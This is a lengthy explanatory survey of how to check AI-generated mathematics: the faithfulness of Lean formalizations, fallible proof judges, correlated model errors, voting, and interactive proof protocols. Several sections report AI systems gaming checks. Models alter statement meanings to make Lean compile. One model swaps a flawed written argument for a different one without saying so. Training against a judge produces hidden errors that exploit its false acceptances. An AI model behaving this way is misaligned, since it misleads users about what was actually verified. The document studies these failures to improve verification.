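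The classification of finite simple groups lists the groups from which all finite groups are built. The list contains several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom Math's system has proved a formal version of the classification. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from the AI-generated library Tau Ceti, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

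That evidence helps detect only one kind of error. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if a definition were so loose that it also covered many other groups, the theorem would be easier to prove and the proof would still be valid.

Sometimes the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases, or 13%, among the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated the main theorem in these cases. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper gives a proof of the full conjecture in words, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

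### How often translations go wrong

In autoformalization, an AI system translates informal mathematics into a formal language. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 points out of 10 for faithfulness. The most successful system, an agent that combined GPT-5.2 with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced a compiling translation for 87.2% of the statements and an acceptable one for 57.7%. Three people then read all 67 of the agent's translations that had compiled but failed the faithfulness check. A majority confirmed that 54 of them misstated the textbook, which is more than a quarter of the agent's compiling translations.

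Lean's error messages were part of the cause. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and 45 of them were acceptable. With error messages, 203 compiled and 127 were acceptable. The messages nearly tripled the number of good translations, but they also raised the number that compiled and failed from 9 to 76. A model that is trying to get rid of an error can do so by changing what the statement means. When the agent needed only one or two steps, 82.9% of its runs ended in an acceptable translation, compared with 11.5% when it needed 19 to 24 steps. (Statements that take many steps are probably harder to begin with.)

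Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced compiling translations for about 95% of the same statements. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of these, but a closer review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found only 4 translation errors among them. The other rejections came from mistakes by GPT-5.2 or defects in the textbook statements. The models' full error rate is unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Both translating models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

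As translations improve, a larger share of a fallible judge's rejections are mistaken. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and 90% of unfaithful ones. If 300 out of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 faithful ones, so 8% of its rejections are correct.

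Experts make mistakes on research mathematics too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers by hand and reviewed every translation in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the files and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For another 7, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One inequality, for example, contains the logarithm of a quantity that can equal 1. The logarithm is then 0 and the inequality fails. Browning and colleagues corrected everything before releasing the files, and readers had found no further errors by early October.

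Formal Conjectures provides the largest record of errors. Its maintainers classified 291 misstatements they had fixed. In 140 cases, the person or system that wrote the Lean version had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out an assumption. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean represents things, such as natural numbers starting at 0. An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements that were not open problems found at least 14 unfaithful. Of these, 7 had slight changes that left the problem at least as hard, 4 were impossible to prove as stated, and 3 were weaker than intended. Only those 3 could have led to a false acceptance.

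Even a small share of weak statements can account for most of a prover's apparent successes on open problems. Suppose 30 of 1,000 formal statements of open problems are trivial by mistake, and a prover solves all of these but only 1% of the rest. It then reports about 40 solutions, 30 of them worthless. For this reason, Formal Conjectures has a person inspect the statement whenever a proof of an open problem arrives.

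These inspections have had mixed results. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), people reviewed all 44 conjectures about integer sequences that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had resolved and found none misstated. An AI model had chosen the conjectures for being non-trivial, which may have removed some misstated ones. *h1* (2026) lists eight results that a prover obtained from Formal Conjectures, and in two cases the prover succeeded only after someone had corrected the statement.

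The informal source can also be too weak. Problem 728 in the online collection of Paul Erdős's problems concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. It requires a and b to be larger than εn, and a + b to exceed n by more than C log n. As written, the problem is easy for any ε below 1, because setting a = b = n makes both products equal n!n! and meets the other conditions when n is large enough. The website had left out the requirement that a + b exceed n by no more than some multiple of log n. An exact formal translation of the website's wording would therefore have stated a trivial problem.

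### Ways to check a statement

An expert can compare the formal statement with its source, but experts often miss things, as the Annals project found, and they also disagree with one another. On the hardest translations in Zhang and colleagues' study, any two reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. The majority also approved a translation that was false because it had dropped the assumption a ≤ b.

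AI reviewers can find errors that people miss, but they may share blind spots with the model that wrote the translation. *M2F* (2026) therefore uses them only to sort statements and relies on a human audit for the final decision. Meta's experience supports this caution. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the faithfulness checks. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes a Lean user who examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the statements and could not find an accurate formalization.

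Reviewers have less to read when a statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, which people have already examined. However, Mathlib does not yet cover enough mathematics to state every theorem this way. Browning and colleagues sorted 207 Annals papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state formally. They translated 36 of the 40 easiest and none of the 74 hardest. Many theorems in fields such as Riemannian geometry and Lie theory are still essentially impossible to state with Mathlib.

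Even a correct definition can behave in ways its user doesn't expect. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib supplies a default where ordinary mathematics leaves something undefined. For example, it defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. One translation in Zhang and colleagues' study stated that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. This is false in Lean, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions. Shum (2026), in *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, describes a similar fault in an AI-assisted translation of a probability textbook. The first definition of variance compiled, but it gave a number even where the textbook leaves the variance undefined. The repaired definition requires a proof that the variance exists before anyone can use it.

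Tests can expose faults like these. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements within n steps of the identity is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. Formal Conjectures once required this bound to hold for every natural number n, including 0. At n = 0 there is one such element, but C·0ᵈ is 0 whenever d is positive. The integers under addition, a standard example of polynomial growth, would therefore have failed the definition, and a short lemma about them would have revealed the fault. The collection now contains 2,144 test statements. They are most useful for definitions, but they can miss cases nobody thought to test.

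Automatic provers can expose mistakes in formal statements that nobody thought to test for. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof on the collection, and when it proves or disproves a statement, the usual reason is a mistake in the statement. For problems that ask for an answer, a prover can also try to prove two different answers correct. If the question is "What is the smallest n with n² > 50?" and the translation leaves out "smallest", Lean will accept proofs for both 8 and 9. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that this method flagged 225 statements. Two AI judges both rated 187 of them unfaithful and 17 faithful, but reversed their ratings of all 17 when told that Lean had accepted two answers.

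People who do not read Lean can have a model translate the formal statement into ordinary language, then compare the translation with the original claim. But the model can also make mistakes when translating back. Given Buzzard's faulty lines, it may recognize Fermat's Last Theorem from the name and write "no positive integers", so the user does not see the error in the code. It helps to hide the original claim from the model and remove names that identify the theorem, but someone still has to check that the translation matches the code.

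Another approach is to get two formal translations of a statement separately and have Lean prove that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues paired 40 expert-confirmed translations with other accepted translations of the same textbook statements, making 183 pairs. An automatic search proved 113 pairs equivalent. It left the other 70 undecided, since a failed search does not show that two statements differ. Two translations can also be equivalent but both wrong, if the translators misread the source in the same way.

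The method is more reliable when one of the two statements has already been carefully reviewed. Shum proves that the textbook's definition of the integral agrees with Mathlib's, so a reader who trusts Mathlib can trust both. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (2026) avoids a new translation. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, and the conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. The project copies the definition of "powerful" exactly from Formal Conjectures, and proves in Lean that the conjecture stated there implies its own result for numbers below 10¹⁴. The copied definition counts 0 and 1 as powerful, but this doesn't affect the conjecture, because any three consecutive numbers that include 0 or 1 also include 2, which is not powerful.

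### Whether Lean checked the written argument

Many AI-written papers come with both a written proof and a Lean proof. When someone says of such a paper that "the proof is checked in Lean", listeners may take this to mean any of three things:

1. The formal theorem holds.
2. The written theorem holds.
3. The written argument is the one that Lean checked.

If the trusted base is sound, the kernel's check establishes that the formal theorem holds. If the formal statement is also faithful to the written one, the written theorem holds too. To learn whether Lean checked the written argument, someone has to compare the written and formal proofs step by step.

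Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autoformalization. In one, the system receives a correct formal statement and a written proof, and it succeeds if it produces any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the system has to preserve the meaning of the whole text, including its definitions, lemmas and arguments. The second task is much harder, and only success at it is evidence that the written argument is correct.

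They illustrate the problem with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The claim is true because the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof that used the right factors instead. Someone who checked only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written proof was right.

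This is a predictable result of repeating attempts until Lean accepts one. A faithful translation of a wrong proof will never pass, so the system can succeed only by finding a different argument. *LeanSide* (2026) measured how often something like this happens to single steps in students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In many of these cases, the loop that repaired Lean errors had also corrected the student's mistake. Lean's acceptance is therefore weakest as evidence about a written argument when that argument contains a mistake.

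The same thing has happened in research. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) began with a proof that ChatGPT had drafted. The researchers noticed a gap in the draft only after Harmonic's prover Aristotle had formalized all the results. ChatGPT had wrongly assumed that a certain function never gives the same output for two different inputs. This confused the researchers, because the formal proof was already finished, so they translated it back into words and found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. The published paper uses Aristotle's version.

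A written proof can also be based on the formal one. Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026 with a proof in Lean, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is an account of that proof for human readers. Working from the formal proof makes it less likely that the two arguments differ, but the translation into words can still introduce errors.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The most prominent mismatch concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A Millennium Prize problem asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced an answer on 8 September. About ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours to prove that a flow driven by a smooth outside force can break down in finite time. Formalizing the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

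There is good evidence that the main formal statement matches the official problem. The official problem lists four alternatives and offers the prize for a proof of any one of them. OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force. Its Lean statement is the one already in Formal Conjectures, apart from technical details such as imports and notation, so OpenAI did not write it to suit its proof.

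A formal statement can match the official text and still differ from what people had in mind. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without an outside force, which the proof leaves open. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes the route to the prize as a "controversial loophole". Lean cannot settle that dispute, because it is about which question the prize should have been offered for.

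Bastounis and colleagues looked instead at the steps of the argument. They compared two estimates in OpenAI's paper with the closest theorems in its Lean code, and neither pair matched. One estimate limits the size of a function N⁻¹F, the solution u of a differential equation Nu = F. To control the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F,

> the paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F;
>
> the Lean code uses the first m + 5.

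Both proofs write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k and add up bounds on their sizes. The paper's bounds shrink like 1/|k|³. The frequencies are two-dimensional, so the total is finite for any power above 2, and the paper's step looks reasonable. The Lean proof uses a cruder bound in which the terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative, so Lean has checked a weaker estimate than the one in the paper.

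The other mismatch is larger. In a proof that two solutions must be equal, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using a single measure of the difference between the solutions. The Lean version also uses a measure of how steeply that difference varies, and reaches its bound by another method. Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the paper's bound from the Lean one. They asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in both places, and it described each one in a little over three minutes. Checking such findings by hand is slow, however.

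The paper's versions of these two steps still need ordinary review. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the estimate with m + 4 derivatives in another proof, because Lean has not checked it. The findings do not cast doubt on the theorem, since the Lean proof reaches the same conclusion from its own weaker estimates. They also do not show that the paper contains an error, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether it does.

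OpenAI describes its code as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. This can reasonably be read to mean only the theorems, in which case the description can be accurate even if the code doesn't follow the paper's argument. Readers who think it also covers the argument can be misled.

### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on what any translator can do. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author chooses one of them, p, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

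> p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x₉. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

If N exists, the remark is elementary algebra, but if the equation has a solution for every n, the remark is about a number that does not exist. A translator that always gave either a faithful translation or the reply "this cannot be translated" would have to know whether N exists.

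No program can determine this for every polynomial. For any computer program M, there is a polynomial p for which the equation has a solution exactly when M stops on input n. N then exists exactly when M runs forever on at least one input. Deciding this is harder than deciding whether M stops on a particular input, which Turing showed no program can do in general. Even a device that could do that would have to check infinitely many inputs to rule out that M runs forever on one of them. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is" make the task harder, without limit. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem", by which they mean any problem with a fixed number of these layers.

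Lean does not prevent the mistake. For the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But Mathlib defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so the code gets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem.

The theorem limits translation in general much more than it limits the translation of ordinary papers. It concerns a single method that has to work for every polynomial, whereas a paper usually defines a few objects and gives reasons why they exist. If it gives no reason, the translator can ask for one. The theorem also applies only to a translator that must always reach a verdict. A program that translated the remark only after proving that N exists would never make this mistake, although it would leave some meaningful remarks untranslated. Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy translator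 must sometimes decline to answer. Mathematicians face the same limit if they follow any fixed procedure, yet they can still read one another's papers.

Recorded errors also suggest that faulty translation causes more misstatements than this kind of ambiguity does. In 252 of the 291 misstatements in Formal Conjectures, the source was accurate and explicit but was translated incorrectly. Only 23 came from conventions that the source left unstated. Browning and colleagues found such conventions in Annals papers, including which of several definitions of the Fourier transform was being used and what counted as a solution to a differential equation. When the intended meaning was unclear, they wrote to the paper's authors to ask.

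## Choosing among unformalized proofs with a fallible judge

Many AI-written proofs are never checked with a proof assistant, including those in more than half of OpenAI's October papers. Someone choosing among several drafts of such a proof has to rely on a judge, either a person or a model. The chance that an approved draft is correct depends on how often the judge errs and how many of the drafts are correct.

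Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, t the rate at which the judge accepts correct proofs, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A share pt of all drafts is both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong but accepted, so

> P(correct | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that 30% of the drafts are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it accepts 270 correct ones and 70 wrong ones, so an accepted proof has a 79% chance of being correct. On a harder problem, where only 1% of the drafts are correct, the same judge accepts 9 correct drafts and 99 wrong ones. An accepted proof then has an 8% chance of being correct, although the judge still classifies 90% of the drafts correctly.

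On hard problems, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong proofs (f) matters far more than the rate at which it accepts correct ones (t). If the judge accepted every correct proof, the 8% would rise only to 9%. If it accepted 1% of wrong proofs instead of 10%, the figure would rise to 48%. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that current models are weaker at rejecting invalid proofs than at accepting valid ones.

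In the extreme case, none of the drafts is correct. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts by a weaker model at two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them (85%), but all 7 proofs it accepted were wrong.

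### Sampling until the judge accepts

With a sound checker, every accepted proof is correct, so generating more drafts raises the chance of getting a correct proof. With a fallible judge, more drafts raise the chance that one is accepted, but don't make the accepted proof more likely to be correct. In the first example above, the judge accepts any given draft with probability 0.34, so it accepts at least one of ten independent drafts with probability 1 − 0.66¹⁰, or 98%. The first proof it accepts is correct with probability 79%, however many drafts it rejected before.

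Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, puts both facts into one formula. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the judge accepts a draft, then N drafts produce a correct accepted proof with probability

> (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor, the chance that an accepted proof is correct, is 79% on the easier problem and 8% on the harder one, regardless of how many drafts are sampled. The second factor, the yield, approaches 1 as N grows. On the harder problem, 50 drafts therefore almost guarantee an accepted proof, but that proof is wrong 11 times out of 12.

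For a mixed set of problems, more sampling lowers the share of accepted proofs that are correct. Suppose p is 0.3 for half of the problems and 0 for the rest. If the model gets one attempt at each problem, 61% of the accepted proofs are correct. If it keeps trying until the judge accepts something, only 40% are, because the judge eventually accepts a wrong proof for every problem where p is 0.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming, where tests act as the judge. They sampled programs from various models, kept those that passed a standard set of tests, and ran these through a much more thorough set. Among the programs they kept, those from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. In many cases, even unlimited attempts by a weak model could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading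 model.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked when it is better to stop. If a correct program earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and no program scores 0, then submitting an accepted program raises the expected score only if it is correct with probability above c/(1 + c). For c = 4 the threshold is 80%, so a user should submit nothing if only 79% of the programs the judge accepts are correct. In the experiments with c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models examined, even when computing was treated as free. The easy tasks were soon solved, and further attempts mostly added wrong programs for the hard ones.

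Iyengar's later tests, on three sets of programming problems, show that f is higher for stronger models, whose wrong programs are more likely to pass. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because stronger models also write more correct programs, and the larger p can outweigh the larger f. But a judge's error rate measured on one model's proofs may underestimate its error rate on a better model's proofs.

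Iyengar recommends measuring these rates on a small set of problems with known verdicts before deciding how to divide a budget between drafts and judging. On new problems, plans made this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. However, the new problems came from the same collections as the measured ones, and nobody has a comparable set of solved examples for a famous open problem.

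### Adding a second judge

Suppose a user accepts a proof only if two judges approve it, and each judge approves 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both approve 81% of the correct proofs and 1% of the wrong ones. If 30% of the proofs are correct, an accepted proof is then correct with probability 0.243/(0.243 + 0.007), or 97%. If the second judge always gives the same verdict as the first, the probability is 79%, the same as with one judge.

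| Second judge | p = 0.3 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one with the same errors | 79% | 8% |
| Accepts half of the wrong proofs that the first accepts | 87% | 14% |
| Independent errors | 97% | 45% |

(In the middle row, the second judge accepts 90% of the correct proofs that pass the first.)

Asking the same model again gives some protection, because its verdicts vary randomly, but less than asking an independent judge would. Suppose one wrong proof in six contains a subtle error that the model misses 60% of the time, and the model always catches the other wrong proofs. Its f is again 0.1. Requiring two acceptances now gives 85%, instead of the 97% that independent verdicts would give. This is because a wrong proof that has passed once must contain a subtle error, so it has a 60% chance of passing again.

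Taking a majority vote over many verdicts from this model does worse than asking it once. The majority accepts nearly all correct proofs but also nearly all the subtly wrong ones, because the model accepts each of those more often than not. So t rises from 0.9 to about 1, f rises from 0.1 to about 0.17, and the chance that an accepted proof is correct falls from 79% to 72%. Iyengar proves more generally that, with many drafts to choose from, majority voting hurts exactly when it multiplies f by a larger factor than t. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. They did not meet it on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions.

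Mahdavi and colleagues had little success with these remedies on written proofs. A majority vote over five verdicts did not solve GPT-5's problem with the 48 olympiad proofs. Averaging the scores of different judges generally failed to beat the best single judge. They also asked a model to judge each step separately and accepted a proof only if every step passed. This made acceptances more trustworthy but led to many more rejections of correct proofs, as one would expect when a long proof has many steps that the judge could wrongly reject.

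### Why models share errors

Models learn from much the same books, papers and websites, so a model checking a proof will often accept the same false lemmas as the model that wrote it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a setup where one model attacks another's economic theory, and warns that the attack would miss a flawed lemma that both models accept.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models in pairs on one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Part of the gap may exist because some wrong answers are more tempting, but shared errors make a second model's opinion less useful whatever their cause. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company,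 and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the overlap as an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

> n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts, and had them say which of two responses was better. The ten judges had ρ = 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Even a thousand judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five. The formula describes how precisely a panel's average error rate can be estimated, so it doesn't directly predict how often a majority will be right.

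Errors overlapped more among better judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A panel that mixed frontier models with small ones had more varied errors, but its majority was right slightly less often than that of the three strong judges (91.5% against 93.3%). Adding different judges therefore helps only if they are accurate enough. These results are for comparing general responses, and the figures for proofs could be different.

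### What happens when a model learns from the judge

Plain resampling doesn't change f, because the model writes each draft without knowing the earlier verdicts. Training a model on a judge's verdicts, or having it revise a draft until the judge approves, can raise f even though the judge stays the same.

Suppose 90% of a model's wrong proofs contain obvious errors and 10% contain well-hidden ones. If the judge accepts 1% of the first group and 91% of the second, f is 0.1. Training rewards the model whenever the judge accepts a proof, so it discourages obvious errors much more strongly than hidden ones. If proofs with hidden errors come to make up 40% of the wrong proofs, f rises to 0.37. With p still at 0.3, the probability that an accepted proof is correct falls from 79% to 51%.

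Training may also raise p, as intended. But the judge's acceptance rate rises whether the proofs get better or their mistakes get harder to spot, so the rate alone can't show which has happened. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers in training, finds that model judges tend towards accepting and that models can often exploit the judges' false acceptances. A judge that isn't used in training or revision gives a fairer estimate, for the same reason that it helps to keep one kernel out of a proof search.

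### Voting on answers

For problems with a short final answer, a user doesn't need a judge. The model solves the problem many times, and a program picks the most common answer. This works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. If 40% of attempts end in the correct answer, 12, and the other 60% are scattered over dozens of other numbers, a vote over many attempts will almost certainly choose 12.

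If a model's most common answer is wrong, adding more votes makes that answer more likely to win. Iyengar reports that majority voting with Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, levelled off at about 43% accuracy on a set of competition problems, although the correct answer appeared at least once for 98% of them. So for more than half of the problems, the model had produced the correct answer but the vote picked another.

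Voting works poorly for proofs. Every attempt to prove a theorem ends with the same conclusion, so conclusions can't be used to choose among them, and two correct proofs may have hardly a sentence in common. A program could count how many drafts use induction or contradiction, but the less common method may be the one that works. A model could instead judge which drafts contain the same argument, but its judgments would add a new source of error.

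A tournament can choose among proofs even when their texts don't match. A model compares proofs in pairs, and the one it judges better advances. Mahdavi and colleagues generated 256 proofs of one olympiad problem, narrowed them to 16 by such a tournament, and chose the finalist with the best average over 32 verdicts. This method picked a correct proof half the time, while a simpler baseline never did. But a tournament produces a winner even if every proof is wrong, so the winning proof still needs a verdict on whether it is correct.

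### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well when a task splits into small steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

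A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, chose each move. The call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. A program repeated the call until one answer had at least three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next step. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

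If a single answer is correct with probability q and only one wrong answer competes with it, the correct one is first to lead by k votes with probability

> qᵏ / (qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ).

If q = 0.999, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero without voting, about 35% with a required lead of two votes, and 99.9% with a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes.

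The system completed the puzzle without error. The errors in individual votes were not fully independent. One step took 18 rounds of voting, and before the program discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than chance would explain. But in two separate runs on 10,000 sample steps, no step went wrong both times, so another vote usually corrected an error.

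Most proofs lack the features that made this possible. Every step in the experiment had one expected answer, so a program could count identical answers. A mathematician halfway through a proof may have several good ways to continue but no list of them. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the models a strategy, and finding one is often the hardest part of a proof. They call choosing the steps an open problem, but report promising early experiments in which models vote on how to break up large multiplications.

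Voting also needs q above one half when one wrong answer competes with the right one. If a common misconception lowers q to 0.4 at some step, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of getting that step right to 23%. Voting is best suited to routine calculations and long lists of similar cases, which an ordinary program can often do without a language model.

### Checks with a proven limit on error

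The f of a judge is an average over the wrong proofs that somebody happened to test. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, limit false acceptance for every false claim and every way of defending it. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with much less, and the verifier bases its questions on its own coin flips. Such a system has to satisfy probabilistic versions of completeness and soundness:

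- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier, always or almost always.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above a fixed number s.

The sumcheck protocol shows how coin flips can achieve this. Let g(x, y) = x + 2xy, and suppose a dishonest prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 5. The true total is 4. All calculations use remainders on division by 101.

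1. The verifier asks for the formula h(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which must be a straight line. The true formula is 4x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. To support the claim, the prover has to send a different line, such as 5x.
2. The verifier picks a random r from 0 to 100 and asks the prover to show that g(r, 0) + g(r, 1) = 5r. The lines 4x and 5x meet only at 0, so the prover now has to defend another false claim unless r happens to be 0.
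3. The verifier asks for g(r, y) as a formula in y. The prover must again send a wrong line to keep the totals consistent. The verifier picks a random q, calculates g(r, q) itself and compares. Two different lines agree at one point at most, so the lie survives with probability at most 1/101.

A dishonest prover therefore succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%, whatever strategy it uses. Its chance of passing ten runs with fresh random numbers is below one in 10¹⁷. Adding the four values directly would be easier here, but with 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ values to add and only 50 rounds of questions. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalizes the protocol in Isabelle, including a proof of the limit on its error.

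The random numbers have to be unpredictable. A prover who knew in advance that r would be 0 could send 5x and pass the check. Fixing and publishing the random choices would make this check repeatable but destroy its guarantee.

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes Adi Shamir's 1992 result that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question has an interactive proof. It also describes the PCP theorem, which concerns written proofs. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof", a proof written in a redundant code that spreads any error over much of the text. The checker reads only a few randomly chosen bits. If the claim is false, the checker rejects any text with probability at least one half, so 20 independent checks would all accept a false claim less than once in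 a million times.

These limits can replace f in the selection formula. If t = 1, the error limit is one in a million, and 1% of claims are true, then an accepted claim is true with probability at least 99.99%. Training a prover against the verifier cannot push the verifier's error above the limit, because the limit holds for every prover. But a prover that makes a thousand attempts at a false claim could get at least one accepted with probability up to one in a thousand. Running more checks per attempt can lower the limit as far as the user likes.

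### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains language models to prove their answers to a verifier. A model is "self-proving" if it usually gives a correct answer and convinces a sound verifier of it. The model's success rate is an average over the questions users ask, but the verifier's soundness holds for each question, so a user can rely on an answer that passes the verifier without knowing the model's average accuracy.

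They tested the idea on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, the model supplies two whole numbers, −1 and 1, that satisfy 12 × (−1) + 18 × 1 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 12 and 18. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. No pair of numbers would make the verifier accept a wrong answer such as 3, so the error limit in this case is zero.

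An ordinary small model got 99.8% of the answers right but proved none of them. After training on examples of accepted proofs, a similar model proved 60.3% of its answers, and further training on the verifier's verdicts raised this to 78.3%. A model that also learned from the intermediate steps of the calculation got 98.6% of the answers right and proved 96.0%. A few of its correct answers therefore lacked a valid proof, but the user can see which ones.

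Amit and colleagues had to design a verifier for this one task, and their method needs a separately trained model for each new task. The verifier also depends on an exact definition of a correct answer, just as the sumcheck verifier needs the formula for g to make its final comparison. A claim such as "this text proves the theorem" has no such formula, because mathematicians have never fully specified what counts as an acceptable step in a proof written in ordinary language.

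*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines the case where the verifier is a person who can make mistakes, and notes that earlier work on such conversations assumed an idealized verifier and independent rounds. To give the same guarantee as sumcheck, a human or model judge would need a proven limit on how often it accepts a false argument, whatever the prover writes. Testing the judge on sample proofs cannot establish that limit, because the next prover may write something unlike any of the samples.

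The soundness of these methods does carry over to a theorem that already has a formal statement and a formal proof. Someone could in principle encode the 62 gigabytes of proof terms for the Riemann hypothesis as a probabilistically checkable proof, so that a checker would have to read only a tiny part of it. But a kernel can already check those proof terms in minutes, and a reader would still have to decide whether the formal statement is faithful.

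## How well models and mathematicians judge written proofs

No theorem sets an upper bound on how often a mathematician or a model will accept a wrong written proof. People can only estimate the rate, by testing judges on proofs that experts have graded or by waiting for errors to be found in proofs the judges accepted.

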